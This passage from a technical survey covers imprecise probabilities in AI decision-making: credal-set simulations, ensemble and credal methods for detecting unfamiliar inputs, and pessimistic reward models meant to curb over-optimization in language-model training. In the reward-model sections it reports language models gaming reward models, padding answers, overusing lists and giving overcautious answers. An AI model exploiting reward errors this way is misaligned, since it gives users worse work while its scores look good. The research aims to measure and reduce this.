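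The remaining option is to start with a narrower set. Radzvilas and colleagues accept that this would improve performance, but it would also represent the player's initial ignorance less faithfully. They call this tradeoff the ambiguity dilemma.

The task suited Stan in several ways. The coin's bias never changed, he knew that the tosses were independent, and no bet could lose more than 1. The evidence also outweighed his prior almost immediately. A precise player with one of the stubborn priors from the imprecise players' sets would have done badly on some of the coins. The trap experiment, by contrast, combined a stubborn prior with a possible loss of 1,000 that came without warning. The two experiments suggest that a wide credal set is more useful when mistakes can cause very large losses and early evidence is misleading, and less useful when losses are small and evidence is plentiful.

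### Belief inertia

At the extreme, the range never narrows at all, as in Rinard's urn example. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The formula for the range shows how it depends on the most stubborn priors in the set:

| Strongest priors in the set | Range after 90 heads in 100 | Range after 9,000 heads in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 tosses | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.899 to 0.900 |
| Worth 100 tosses | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.89 to 0.90 |
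| Worth 10,000 tosses | 0.01 to 0.999 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Without a limit, a maxmin player would abstain from every bet priced strictly between 0 and 1. A limit determines how many observations the agent needs before it acts on them. For an AI agent, a limit that requires 10,000 observations might be reasonable for an action that could destroy a power grid but far too demanding for a film recommendation.

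Inertia can also be deliberate, as it was for the maxmin agent with the two levers. Designers of such an agent have to decide in advance whether its environment is hostile enough to justify ignoring past results.

### Which beliefs survive selection

In the simulations so far, each agent acts alone. Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, also studied agents whose payoffs depend on one another. They placed 200 agents on a grid of 400 randomly generated decision problems, each with its own credal set. Some agents applied the maxmin or minimax regret rule to the whole set. The expected-utility maximizers each drew one distribution from the set at random and acted on it. After every 50 rounds, new agents replaced the 10 percent with the lowest payoffs. A new agent was more likely to be of a type that had earned more in total. They ran 100 trials of each version, with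 up to 500 generations per trial.

| Type of problem | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Decisions made alone, 3 actions | Minimax regret usually took over |
| Decisions made alone, 5 or 7 actions | Expected utility usually took over |
| Random two-player games | Roughly equal with 3 actions; expected utility strongest with 7 |
| Games that reward choosing the same action | Maxmin or minimax regret always took over |

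The expected-utility maximizers still rarely survived when Galeazzi and Rich gave them all the same belief. They ran this version because the last result might seem trivial, since agents with the same credal set and the same rule make the same choice, while expected-utility maximizers disagree whenever they draw different beliefs. The ambiguity-averse types also still won in another version, where each ambiguity-averse agent had a slightly different credal set.

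One explanation is that a shared precise belief can lead agents to coordinate on a poor outcome. Suppose two people want to meet at either a bar or a bathroom, and the bar would be better. If each thinks the other is probably heading for the bathroom, both go there. People who leave open where the other will go give more weight to how good each place is. The maxmin and minimax regret rules also often recommend the same action, so agents using one rule tend to coordinate with agents using the other.

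These results depend on how Galeazzi and Rich set up the competition. The expected-utility maximizers had arbitrary beliefs, even in the version where they all shared the same belief. They might have done better if they had all used the centre of the credal set. No agent updated its beliefs from experience, so slow learning couldn't hurt the imprecise agents as it did in the coin-betting task. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 100, so no agent could suffer a catastrophe, and selection favoured those that earned more on average.

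## Experiments on neural networks: ensembles and credal sets as measures of ignorance

In the simulations, programmers wrote the credal sets by hand. A neural network has no list of hypotheses. Training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and the trained network gives a single probability distribution over the possible answers. A cautious agent built on such a network, or a guardrail that relies on the most cautious plausible theory, needs a way to find out where other plausible models would disagree with the network. Researchers have tested methods for this mostly on image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list.

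### What an average hides

Suppose a robot has to judge from a camera image whether a walkway is clear. Crossing is worth 10 if it is clear and −10 if it isn't, and waiting is worth 0. Three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 that it is clear, which average 0.57. Three other networks all give 0.57. A robot that acts on the average crosses in both cases, because the expected value of crossing is a little over 1.

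The first group's estimates span [0.2, 0.9], so crossing could have an expected value anywhere from −6 to 8. A maxmin robot waits if the networks disagree like this and crosses if they all give 0.57. Under maximality, the disagreement permits both options, so the robot falls back on its default.

Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty "epistemic" if more knowledge could reduce it and "aleatoric" if it comes from randomness in the world. The distinction is close to the one between ambiguity and risk. When three networks all output a probability of 0.57, the image may be too blurred to settle the question, whereas wide disagreement suggests that the training data didn't cover the case.

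A common measure of epistemic uncertainty for a credal set is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. For a yes-or-no question, entropy runs from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at even odds. If the set covers probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9, the highest entropy is 1 bit, at 0.5, and the lowest is 0.47 bits, at 0.9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. If three networks give the same probability, it is zero.

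This entropy difference is flawed because it gives the ranges [0.5, 1] and [0, 1] the same maximum score of 1, although the second is twice as wide. For yes-or-no questions, the width of the range is an obvious alternative. The generalized Hartley measure extends this to more than two labels, but computing it requires checking every subset of the labels. Ten labels have 1,024 subsets, and 100 labels have more than 10³⁰.

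Any such score is useful for ranking inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. To apply the maxmin rule, the robot needs the range itself.

### Where the range comes from

The standard method is the deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Training starts from random weights, so repeating it produces a different network each time. Engineers typically train five networks, average their predictions, and treat the spread of those predictions as a sign of ignorance.

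A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights. Calculating this distribution exactly is impractical, so engineers approximate it, for example by switching off random parts of one network and repeating the prediction. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that the common approximations cover only weights close to one solution and therefore underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles have generally done better, although their advantage shrinks once the individual networks' confidence matches their accuracy.

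Several methods turn such outputs into credal sets or produce the sets directly:

- The credal wrapper, from *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024), takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each label. Every distribution within those limits counts as plausible.
- Credal deep ensembles, which the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes, consist of networks that each output a lower and an upper probability for every label.
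- Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, start from several priors and several assumptions about how the data arise, and derive a set of predictions from them. A cheaper relative, in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025), avoids averaging over weights when the network is in use.
- *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) lets a network put weight on sets of labels. If it puts 0.5 on "cat", 0.2 on "dog" and 0.3 on "cat or dog", the probability of a cat lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

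The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only because of randomness in training. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) wanted the members' disagreement to reflect how future inputs may differ from the training data. In their method, CreDRO, one member learns from all the examples in each batch, while each of the others learns only from the hardest examples, with the fraction varying between members down to half the batch. The members are therefore trained for different mixtures of easy and hard cases.

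In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) count a model as plausible if it makes the training data at least α times as probable as the best model does. They approximate the set of plausible models by stopping the training of different ensemble members at different points.

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, use the same definition with a single trained network. They raise or lower the network's score for one label on every input until the training data become too improbable. The label's range on a new input consists of the probabilities the network gives that label during these changes.

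### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In the most common test, networks learn to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and then receive images from other collections as well. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a network assigns higher uncertainty to a random unfamiliar image than to a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

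| Method | House numbers | Scenes | CIFAR-100 | Clothing | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 94.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Credal wrapper | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| Credal deep ensemble | 94.3 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| Credal Bayesian | 90.7 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 85.9 |
| Relative likelihood | 94.8 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| CreDRO | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
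| Decalibration, one network | 89.4 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 84.4 |
| Feature density, one network | 97.3 | 96.9 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 96.9 |

The first six methods each used 20 networks. CreDRO beat the ordinary ensemble on every collection, by 1.9 to 3.5 points, while the other credal methods gained little or did worse.

Even these gains don't all come from using a credal set, because the ordinary ensemble's score used a different measure, mutual information. This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the credal set from the effect of the measure. They treated the same outputs, from six kinds of ensemble and Bayesian network, either as equally weighted predictions or as a credal set.

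When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, mutual information scored 76.6 percent on average, and the credal set with the generalized Hartley measure scored 83.0 percent. Equally weighted predictions scored 81.7 percent with another measure, based on how far the ensemble members lie from a central prediction. Changing the measure therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement without a credal set. The credal set with the popular entropy difference scored only 78.0 percent.

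The last row of the table is also awkward for credal methods, because feature density beat most or all of them on three of the five collections without producing a credal set. Feature density checks whether the network's internal representation of an image resembles those of the training images. This may be enough for an agent that only has to recognize an unfamiliar situation and call a mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent also relies on similarity to past situations. Hofman and colleagues reply that it is unclear how a measure of familiarity should affect a decision, whereas a range of probabilities gives a range of expected values.

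### Whether the set contains the truth

A lower expectation is a guarantee only if the credal set contains the true distribution. To test whether it does, Löhr and colleagues needed data with known distributions. They used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If 70 people said that it follows, the true probability of that answer counts as 0.7. They also used CIFAR-10 images that about 50 people had labelled and MRI scans that several radiologists had rated.

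Coverage is the share of inputs for which the credal set contains the true distribution. In this first joint comparison of credal methods, members of ordinary ensembles clustered around the best-fitting model, and credal deep ensembles produced ranges almost as narrow as single predictions, so both often had low coverage. The relative-likelihood method could reach high coverage with a low α, which admits worse-fitting models and widens the ranges.

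The wider sets were worse at detecting unfamiliar images. On house numbers, the method's AUROC fell from 94.8 percent at an α of 1 to 73.9 percent at 0.4 and 58.2 percent at 0.2. With decalibration, it fell from 89.4 percent to 30.3 percent at an α of 0.4, which means the familiar images usually got higher uncertainty than the unfamiliar ones.

A credal set wide enough to contain the truth may be wide almost everywhere, so a maxmin agent would stop in familiar situations too. A narrower set can better signal when to stop, but its lower expectation is then not a reliable minimum. The proofs about worst-case agents require the set to contain the truth, while most of the experiments test how well it signals when to stop.

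Conformal prediction guarantees coverage even if the network is poor. Suppose engineers hold out 999 labelled cases from training and record the probability the network assigned to the right label in each. They set a threshold at the 900th highest of these probabilities. For a new case, the system lists every label whose probability is at least that high. The list contains the right label at least 90 percent of the time.

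The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the new case could just as well have been one of the 999. A change of camera can violate this assumption, and so can an agent's own actions if they lead it into new situations. The 90 percent is also only an average over all cases, so a system that is right on 99 percent of common cases and 9 percent of rare ones meets the target if rare cases make up a tenth of the total.

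Engineers can calibrate credal sets in a similar way. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves that if the sets contain the true distribution for 95 percent of inputs, lists of labels built from them can include the correct label with the desired probability on each of those inputs. The proof doesn't identify the other 5 percent, which may well include the dangerous cases.

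### Abstaining, and what it costs

A more practical test lets a system pass the cases it is most uncertain about to an expert and measures its accuracy on the rest. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran this test on Camelyon17, a set of medical tissue images. They trained the networks on images from three hospitals and tested them on images from two others that used different scanners. Averaged over all abstention rates, accuracy was 96.8 percent with the credal set and the generalized Hartley measure, and 96.4 percent with mutual information. The differences were also small on other datasets, partly because the networks made few errors to begin with.

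Wang, Faza and colleagues compared training methods using the same hospitals, and CreDRO did best. As the credal deep ensemble deferred more cases, its accuracy on the rest fell, so it was deferring cases it would have got right and keeping ones it got wrong. The same method had detected unfamiliar images about as well as an ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10, so success on standard benchmarks is weak evidence of how a method will behave after a realistic change in the data.

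The clearest disadvantage of ensembles is the computing time they need. In Hofman and colleagues' measurements, training one small image network took 2,136 seconds, training ten for a credal wrapper took 21,363 seconds, and the credal Bayesian method took almost 30,000 seconds. Predictions from ten networks also took about eight times as long as decalibrated predictions from one.

A credal method can take little longer to train than an ordinary ensemble. Training five CreDRO networks, for example, took 5 percent longer than training five ordinary ones. Calculating the entropy difference took 116 seconds on a test set for which making the predictions took 1.9 seconds, so a robot that has to decide quickly would do better to use the ranges directly.

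### When the members agree and are wrong

All the ensemble methods depend on disagreement, but networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. If the three networks that judge the walkway were trained on data without glass barriers, all three might give a probability of 0.95 that the way is clear. The range then has no width, and the maxmin robot walks into the glass. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

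How engineers build an ensemble affects how often its members make the same mistakes. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found that pairs of classifiers gave the same wrong answer more often when their weights lay in the same region of good solutions than when they lay in separate regions. Ensembles that save computation by having members share most of their weights are especially prone to shared mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the members of one popular design make nearly identical predictions.

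Larger networks may make the problem worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) points out that a large network may behave like an average over many smaller models inside it. Suppose these models' predictions vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. If each network averages 100 of them, the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.02, so an ensemble of these networks looks confident even though the models inside them disagree widely.

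Faulty data also affect every member of an ensemble. When Wang, Faza and colleagues gave a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, the AUROC of a five-member CreDRO ensemble on house numbers fell from 96.6 to 88.9 percent. The ensemble still did better than the other credal methods, so deliberately making its members differ helped, but not enough to prevent the drop.

Combining models from different companies may reduce an ensemble's shared errors, but it doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 percent if their errors had been random. Models from the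 same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak members with more accurate ones may therefore make disagreement within an ensemble a less reliable sign of error.

Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere:

- *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 models that answer questions about images carry the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters.
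- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which is about rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 across four sets of questions.
- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four GPT and Claude models all failed 6 of 46 difficult science questions. The wrong answers that models from the two families shared tended to be confident ones, though the sample is too small to settle how common this is.

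Taking the whole range can still preserve information that a vote discards. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A credal set that included every model's answer would nearly always have contained a dissenting one when the majority was wrong. But it wouldn't have identified which model to trust, and one mistaken model could make a maxmin agent hesitate when the other 14 were right.

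### How far the methods reach

Few developers could afford to train five copies of a leading language model just to compare them. Training several small add-ons to one model is cheaper, but the resulting models share nearly all their weights and probably many of their errors.

Decalibration avoids retraining because it needs only the model's scores for each label. Hofman and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified 89 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly with English labels but only 9 percent with Swahili labels, about what guessing would achieve. For a picture of a bird with Swahili labels, decalibration appropriately gave every label a wide range of probabilities.

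BiomedCLIP, a medical model, mistook a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, for something else with high confidence and narrow ranges. CLIP, which is much less accurate on skin images, recognized the melanoma but had wider ranges. This is only one picture, but it shows why an agent can't treat a narrow range as proof of knowledge. Decalibration explores only simple adjustments to one model's scores, so it can miss an error deeper in the model.

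Hofman and colleagues leave language models for future work. Other researchers have begun to adapt random-set networks to them, and *XU-RS* (2026) is about explaining the width of the resulting credal sets. Open-ended text is harder than image classification because it has no fixed list of answers. Two models may put very different probabilities on the next word because they phrase the same fact differently, or they may agree on the wording of a falsehood. Reward models are easier to start with, since each gives an answer a single score and a few of them are enough to produce a range of scores.

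## Experiments on language-model training: pessimistic reward models

Reward models are a natural place to try pessimism in language-model training because their errors cause visible damage. Their scores predict which of two answers people will prefer. In the standard method, a one-point lead predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time.

Developers use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the system outputs the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

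Both methods favor answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets a higher score than any good answer. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 answers yields a worthless one about 1 percent of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 does so 63 percent of the time. As optimization increases, the reward model's score keeps rising, while true quality typically rises at first and then falls, a pattern researchers call over-optimization.

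Measuring reward model overoptimization requires a true reward to compare with the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a design in which a large "gold" reward model takes the place of human raters. It labels the training pairs for smaller proxy models and later scores the results of optimizing against them.

### Scoring answers with an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this design to test three ways of combining the scores of several reward models. The system can take their mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the mean. Here is how the rules would treat three invented answers:

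| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Wrong, but one model overrates it | 3.0, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Padded, and all three overrate it | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The mean ranks the wrong answer above the correct one, and the two pessimistic rules rank the correct one above the wrong one. All three rules rank the padded answer first.

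Taking the lowest score for each answer is stricter than applying the maxmin rule to whole policies, because the worst case for each answer can come from a different reward model. It also requires the models' scores to be comparable. Preference data determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so one model might score every answer to a question 10 points higher than another does. The lowest score would then always come from the second model, unless training also pulls the models' scores towards a common zero.

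Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among people. When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimization, but averaging the proxies' scores did when the labels were noisy. With the pessimistic rules, the final gold score was about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean and about 75 percent higher when they were noisy, so pessimism did not make the system less useful here.

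In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when training rewarded their mean, but only about 20 percent when it penalized their variance. This suggests that the language model had been exploiting the errors of individual proxies, and that the variance penalty largely stopped it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later achieved similar protection using fewer computing resources, with one network that had three outputs.

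### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But two reward models built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

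On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. Selection with five reward models won 87.3 percent of the time when all five were built on the same original model, and 90 percent when they were built on different ones. Taking the lowest score generally did worse than other ways of combining scores, although cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on this task. The improvement therefore came more from the diversity of the reward models than from pessimism.

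Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that the members had in common:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the human data.
- Summaries doubled in length, although the ones people preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

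Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the scores from an ensemble's reward models can differ usefully on borderline answers, while all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. The label noise in Coste and colleagues' experiments was less likely to cause this problem, because random mislabelling doesn't consistently favour lists or long answers.

Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training with an ensemble that has a shared bias leads to the policy that best fits the biased average.

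### Training the reward model against its own policy

A single reward model can also learn to be pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, published such a method, called PET, in May 2025. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the preference data.
2. Repeatedly use it to select the best of 64 answers, and adjust it to lower the scores of those answers relative to ordinary ones. The model must still predict people's preferences, which keeps it from becoming pessimistic about everything.
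3. Train the language model on the resulting scores.

The second step searches for the least favourable reward function that still fits the data, so it approximates the maxmin rule without an ensemble. Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid a KL penalty because it can exclude good policies just because they are far from the base policy.

They tested PET on the Reddit summaries with a language model of 1 billion parameters. There was no true reward, so another language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, compared each of the model's summaries with one written by a person. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, with its KL divergence from the base policy in brackets.

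| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Pessimistic training prevented the collapse that the ordinary reward model caused without a KL penalty, but it was barely more useful than the ordinary reward model with the penalty. A second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, did have a true reward, because the model that graded the results had also labelled the training data. On this task, PET scored 98.3 percent, compared with 91.8 percent for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0 percent for the best of the other methods.

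The good result at a divergence of 114 nats suggests that PET was not simply penalizing novelty. It is also surprising, because the reward model was trained against a much weaker form of optimization, choosing the best of 64 answers, which moves a policy at most 3.2 nats from its starting point.

Xu and colleagues' theorem is about best-of-N selection and doesn't cover that later stage. It states that selecting with the pessimistic model does about as well as selecting with any other reward model, provided that the data cover the other model's policy well and the pessimistic model can represent the true reward. The bound is also loose. With rewards from −5 to 5 and a million comparisons, the 95 percent confidence bound on the shortfall is above 23, although no policy can fall short by more than 10.

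### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

A penalty on unfamiliar responses doesn't rely on disagreement between reward models, so it might work even when they share an error. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, from October 2025, combines such a penalty with a new reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers. Training discourages InfoRM from keeping information that doesn't help predict people's preferences.

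The penalty, called IBL, is the distance between a new answer's numbers and the average for answers written before reinforcement learning, adjusted for how much those answers vary. If they have a standard deviation of 2 on one feature and 0.1 on another, and the features are uncorrelated, a shift of 1 counts as a distance of 0.5 on the first and 10 on the second.

The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. No gold score was available, so GPT-4 compared the answers. These are the results for Llama2-7B trained with both InfoRM and IBL:

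| Opponent | Helpfulness test: wins, ties, losses (%) | Harmlessness test: wins, ties, losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 60, 29, 11 | 66, 28, 6 |
| Ordinary reward model with a KL penalty | 66, 24, 10 | 43, 41, 16 |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 46, 38, 17 | 51, 34, 15 |
| InfoRM without a penalty | 28, 48, 24 | 39, 45, 16 |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57, 30, 13 | 30, 46, 24 |

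The last two rows isolate the effect of the IBL penalty. It made little difference to helpfulness but improved harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still allowed some reward hacking. A KL penalty reduced helpfulness much more. Most of the advantage over the ensemble probably came from InfoRM itself, since InfoRM beat the ensemble almost as often without IBL.

The experiments also compare pessimistic and averaging ensembles indirectly, because both were tested against InfoRM. On all four sets of test questions, InfoRM won least often against the lowest-score ensemble for the two Llama models, and least often against the averaging ensemble for Mistral and Qwen. Whether pessimism improves on averaging therefore seems to depend on the model.

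To check what the penalty responded to, the researchers had GPT-4 label answers as reward hacking if they were overcautious, off-topic, padded or repetitive. In InfoRM's compressed representation, these answers lay far from ordinary ones, while the trained models' other answers stayed close. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were not reliably cases of hacking. Unfamiliarity was therefore a reliable sign of error only when the reward model had already discarded much of the information irrelevant to preferences. GPT-4 both labelled the answers and judged their quality, so the penalty could still miss any fault that GPT-4 overlooks.

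### Caution in choosing the best of N

*From Curiosity to Caution*, from April 2026, applies a penalty on unfamiliarity to best-of-N selection. Its true reward is clearer, since an answer counts only if it is correct. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical answers. It tends to make larger errors on unusual answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. Researchers have long done the reverse to make agents curious, rewarding similar prediction errors so that agents seek out surprising situations.

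The language model was Llama-3.2-3B. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two tests were MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, which the researchers chose as a test outside mathematics. Peak accuracy is the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, and final accuracy is the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K: peak, final (%) | MATH-500: peak, final (%) | BigBench-Hard: peak, final (%) |
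|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

Caution greatly reduced over-optimization on GSM8K and also raised peak accuracy, so it did not make the system less useful there. On the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model entirely and chose the most familiar answer. The penalty therefore worked on those tests, but not as a pessimistic correction to the reward, because using the reward made the choice worse.

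The penalty seems to have tracked format and familiarity more than correctness. In one case, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. The paper acknowledges that on easier problems, part of the benefit of the penalty alone came from filtering out badly formatted answers. A confident mistake in the usual format would be harder for the penalty to catch.

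Final accuracy on GSM8K also depended on which features the small network had to reproduce. It was at most 74.9 percent when the features came from a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, compared with 81.0 percent for the best version of caution. Making the small network more accurate also tended to hurt performance, because it then reproduced the features of unusual answers too.

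The accompanying theory models each answer as a random point with a bell-shaped distribution in every direction. True reward depends only on familiar features. The learned reward scores those features correctly but also depends on unfamiliar ones. If the familiar and unfamiliar parts of the learned reward have equal variance, ordinary best-of-N selection achieves about 71 percent of the best possible average reward at every N. With a suitable penalty, that percentage approaches 100 as N grows.

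This explains how a penalty can help, but not the fall in the experiments, because in the theory ordinary selection keeps improving as N grows, only more slowly than it should. The theory also assumes that unfamiliar features can't make an answer better, so the penalty never rules out a valuable discovery, but a designer can't make that assumption in practice.

### What the results imply about catastrophic actions

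In all these experiments, the worst outcome was bad text. The harmlessness tests included dangerous requests, but nobody acted on the answers. The results are also averages, which can improve while a rare disaster becomes more likely. If a model caused a disaster once in 10,000 answers, a test with 1,000 questions would miss it about 90 percent of the time.

Ensembles look least promising for preventing such disasters. An unprecedented action is likely to be far from the training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members can all make the same mistake there. PET lowers the scores of bad answers that its own search finds, so a catastrophic action that never appears among the 64 samples may keep a high score.

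Penalties on unfamiliarity are better suited to the problem, but a large enough error can outweigh them. If the reward model overrates an action by 50 points and the penalty is 20, the action's score is still 30 points too high. A catastrophic action may also look routine. For example, a command that deletes the wrong database may differ from an ordinary command by one word. An emergency shutdown, on the other hand, may be penalized as unfamiliar because emergencies are rare. The theory behind caution covers neither case, since it assumes that unfamiliar features have no effect on true reward.

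The systems in these experiments also had to produce an answer when every option scored badly. An agent with a mentor could instead hand over control whenever its best pessimistic score fell below a threshold. A more relevant experiment would let the agent defer in this way, place simulated catastrophes outside the reward model's training data, and count both the catastrophes the agent caused and the safe actions it needlessly refused.

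## Observations of language models choosing under unknown probabilities

Researchers have begun to record how today's language models respond when a prompt leaves out the probabilities. Nobody trained these models to follow the maxmin rule or maximality.

### Ellsberg-style choices

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave a simpler version of Ellsberg's urn problem to open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other holds 50 balls in an unspecified mix. The model picks an urn and wins a prize if a ball drawn from it is red. The researchers varied the size of the prize, the wording and the order of the options.

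Most of the models chose the urn with known probabilities almost every time, far more consistently than people do. One version of Olmo3 mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral. When the prompt stated every probability, Qwen3-4B chose almost exactly by expected value, as long as it reasoned before answering.

The models' near-unanimous choice of the known urn is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it seems, because both urns offered the same prize. Suppose the prize is $30 and a model thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn. Both urns are worth $15 on average, so the model loses nothing by always taking the known one. A model that believed the unknown urn held few red balls would also take the known one.

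Two changes to the test would distinguish between these explanations. If black won instead of red, the pessimist would switch to the unknown urn. If the unknown urn offered an extra dollar, a model that had only been breaking a tie would switch. A maxmin model that put the share of red balls between 40 and 60 percent would switch only for a prize above $37.50, and one that couldn't rule out any mix would never switch.

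The models' attitude toward ambiguity was also easy to change. Qwen3-4B chose the known urn slightly more often when Tak and colleagues told it to act sad. But when they induced sadness by altering its internal activations, it chose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports on GPT-4o and Claude in an Ellsberg task and an insurance task. GPT-4o's choices followed expected utility less closely at higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random. The results for Claude were inconclusive. According to the paper, its method can't separate a real attitude to ambiguity from distorted beliefs or noise.

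A method from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) could help test for ambiguity aversion. A model estimates the probability of an event five times, with no mention of payoffs, and the answers are averaged. It then faces the same decision presented as insurance, a bet or a contract, always with the same break-even probability. At a break-even probability of 25 percent, for example, a premium of 100 buys a payout of 400, and a stake of 100 wins 300. A model that assigns the event a 40 percent probability should accept both. Researchers could add bets against the event. If a risk-neutral model refused slightly favourable bets both for and against the event, no single probability could explain its choices.

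### Sensitivity to wording

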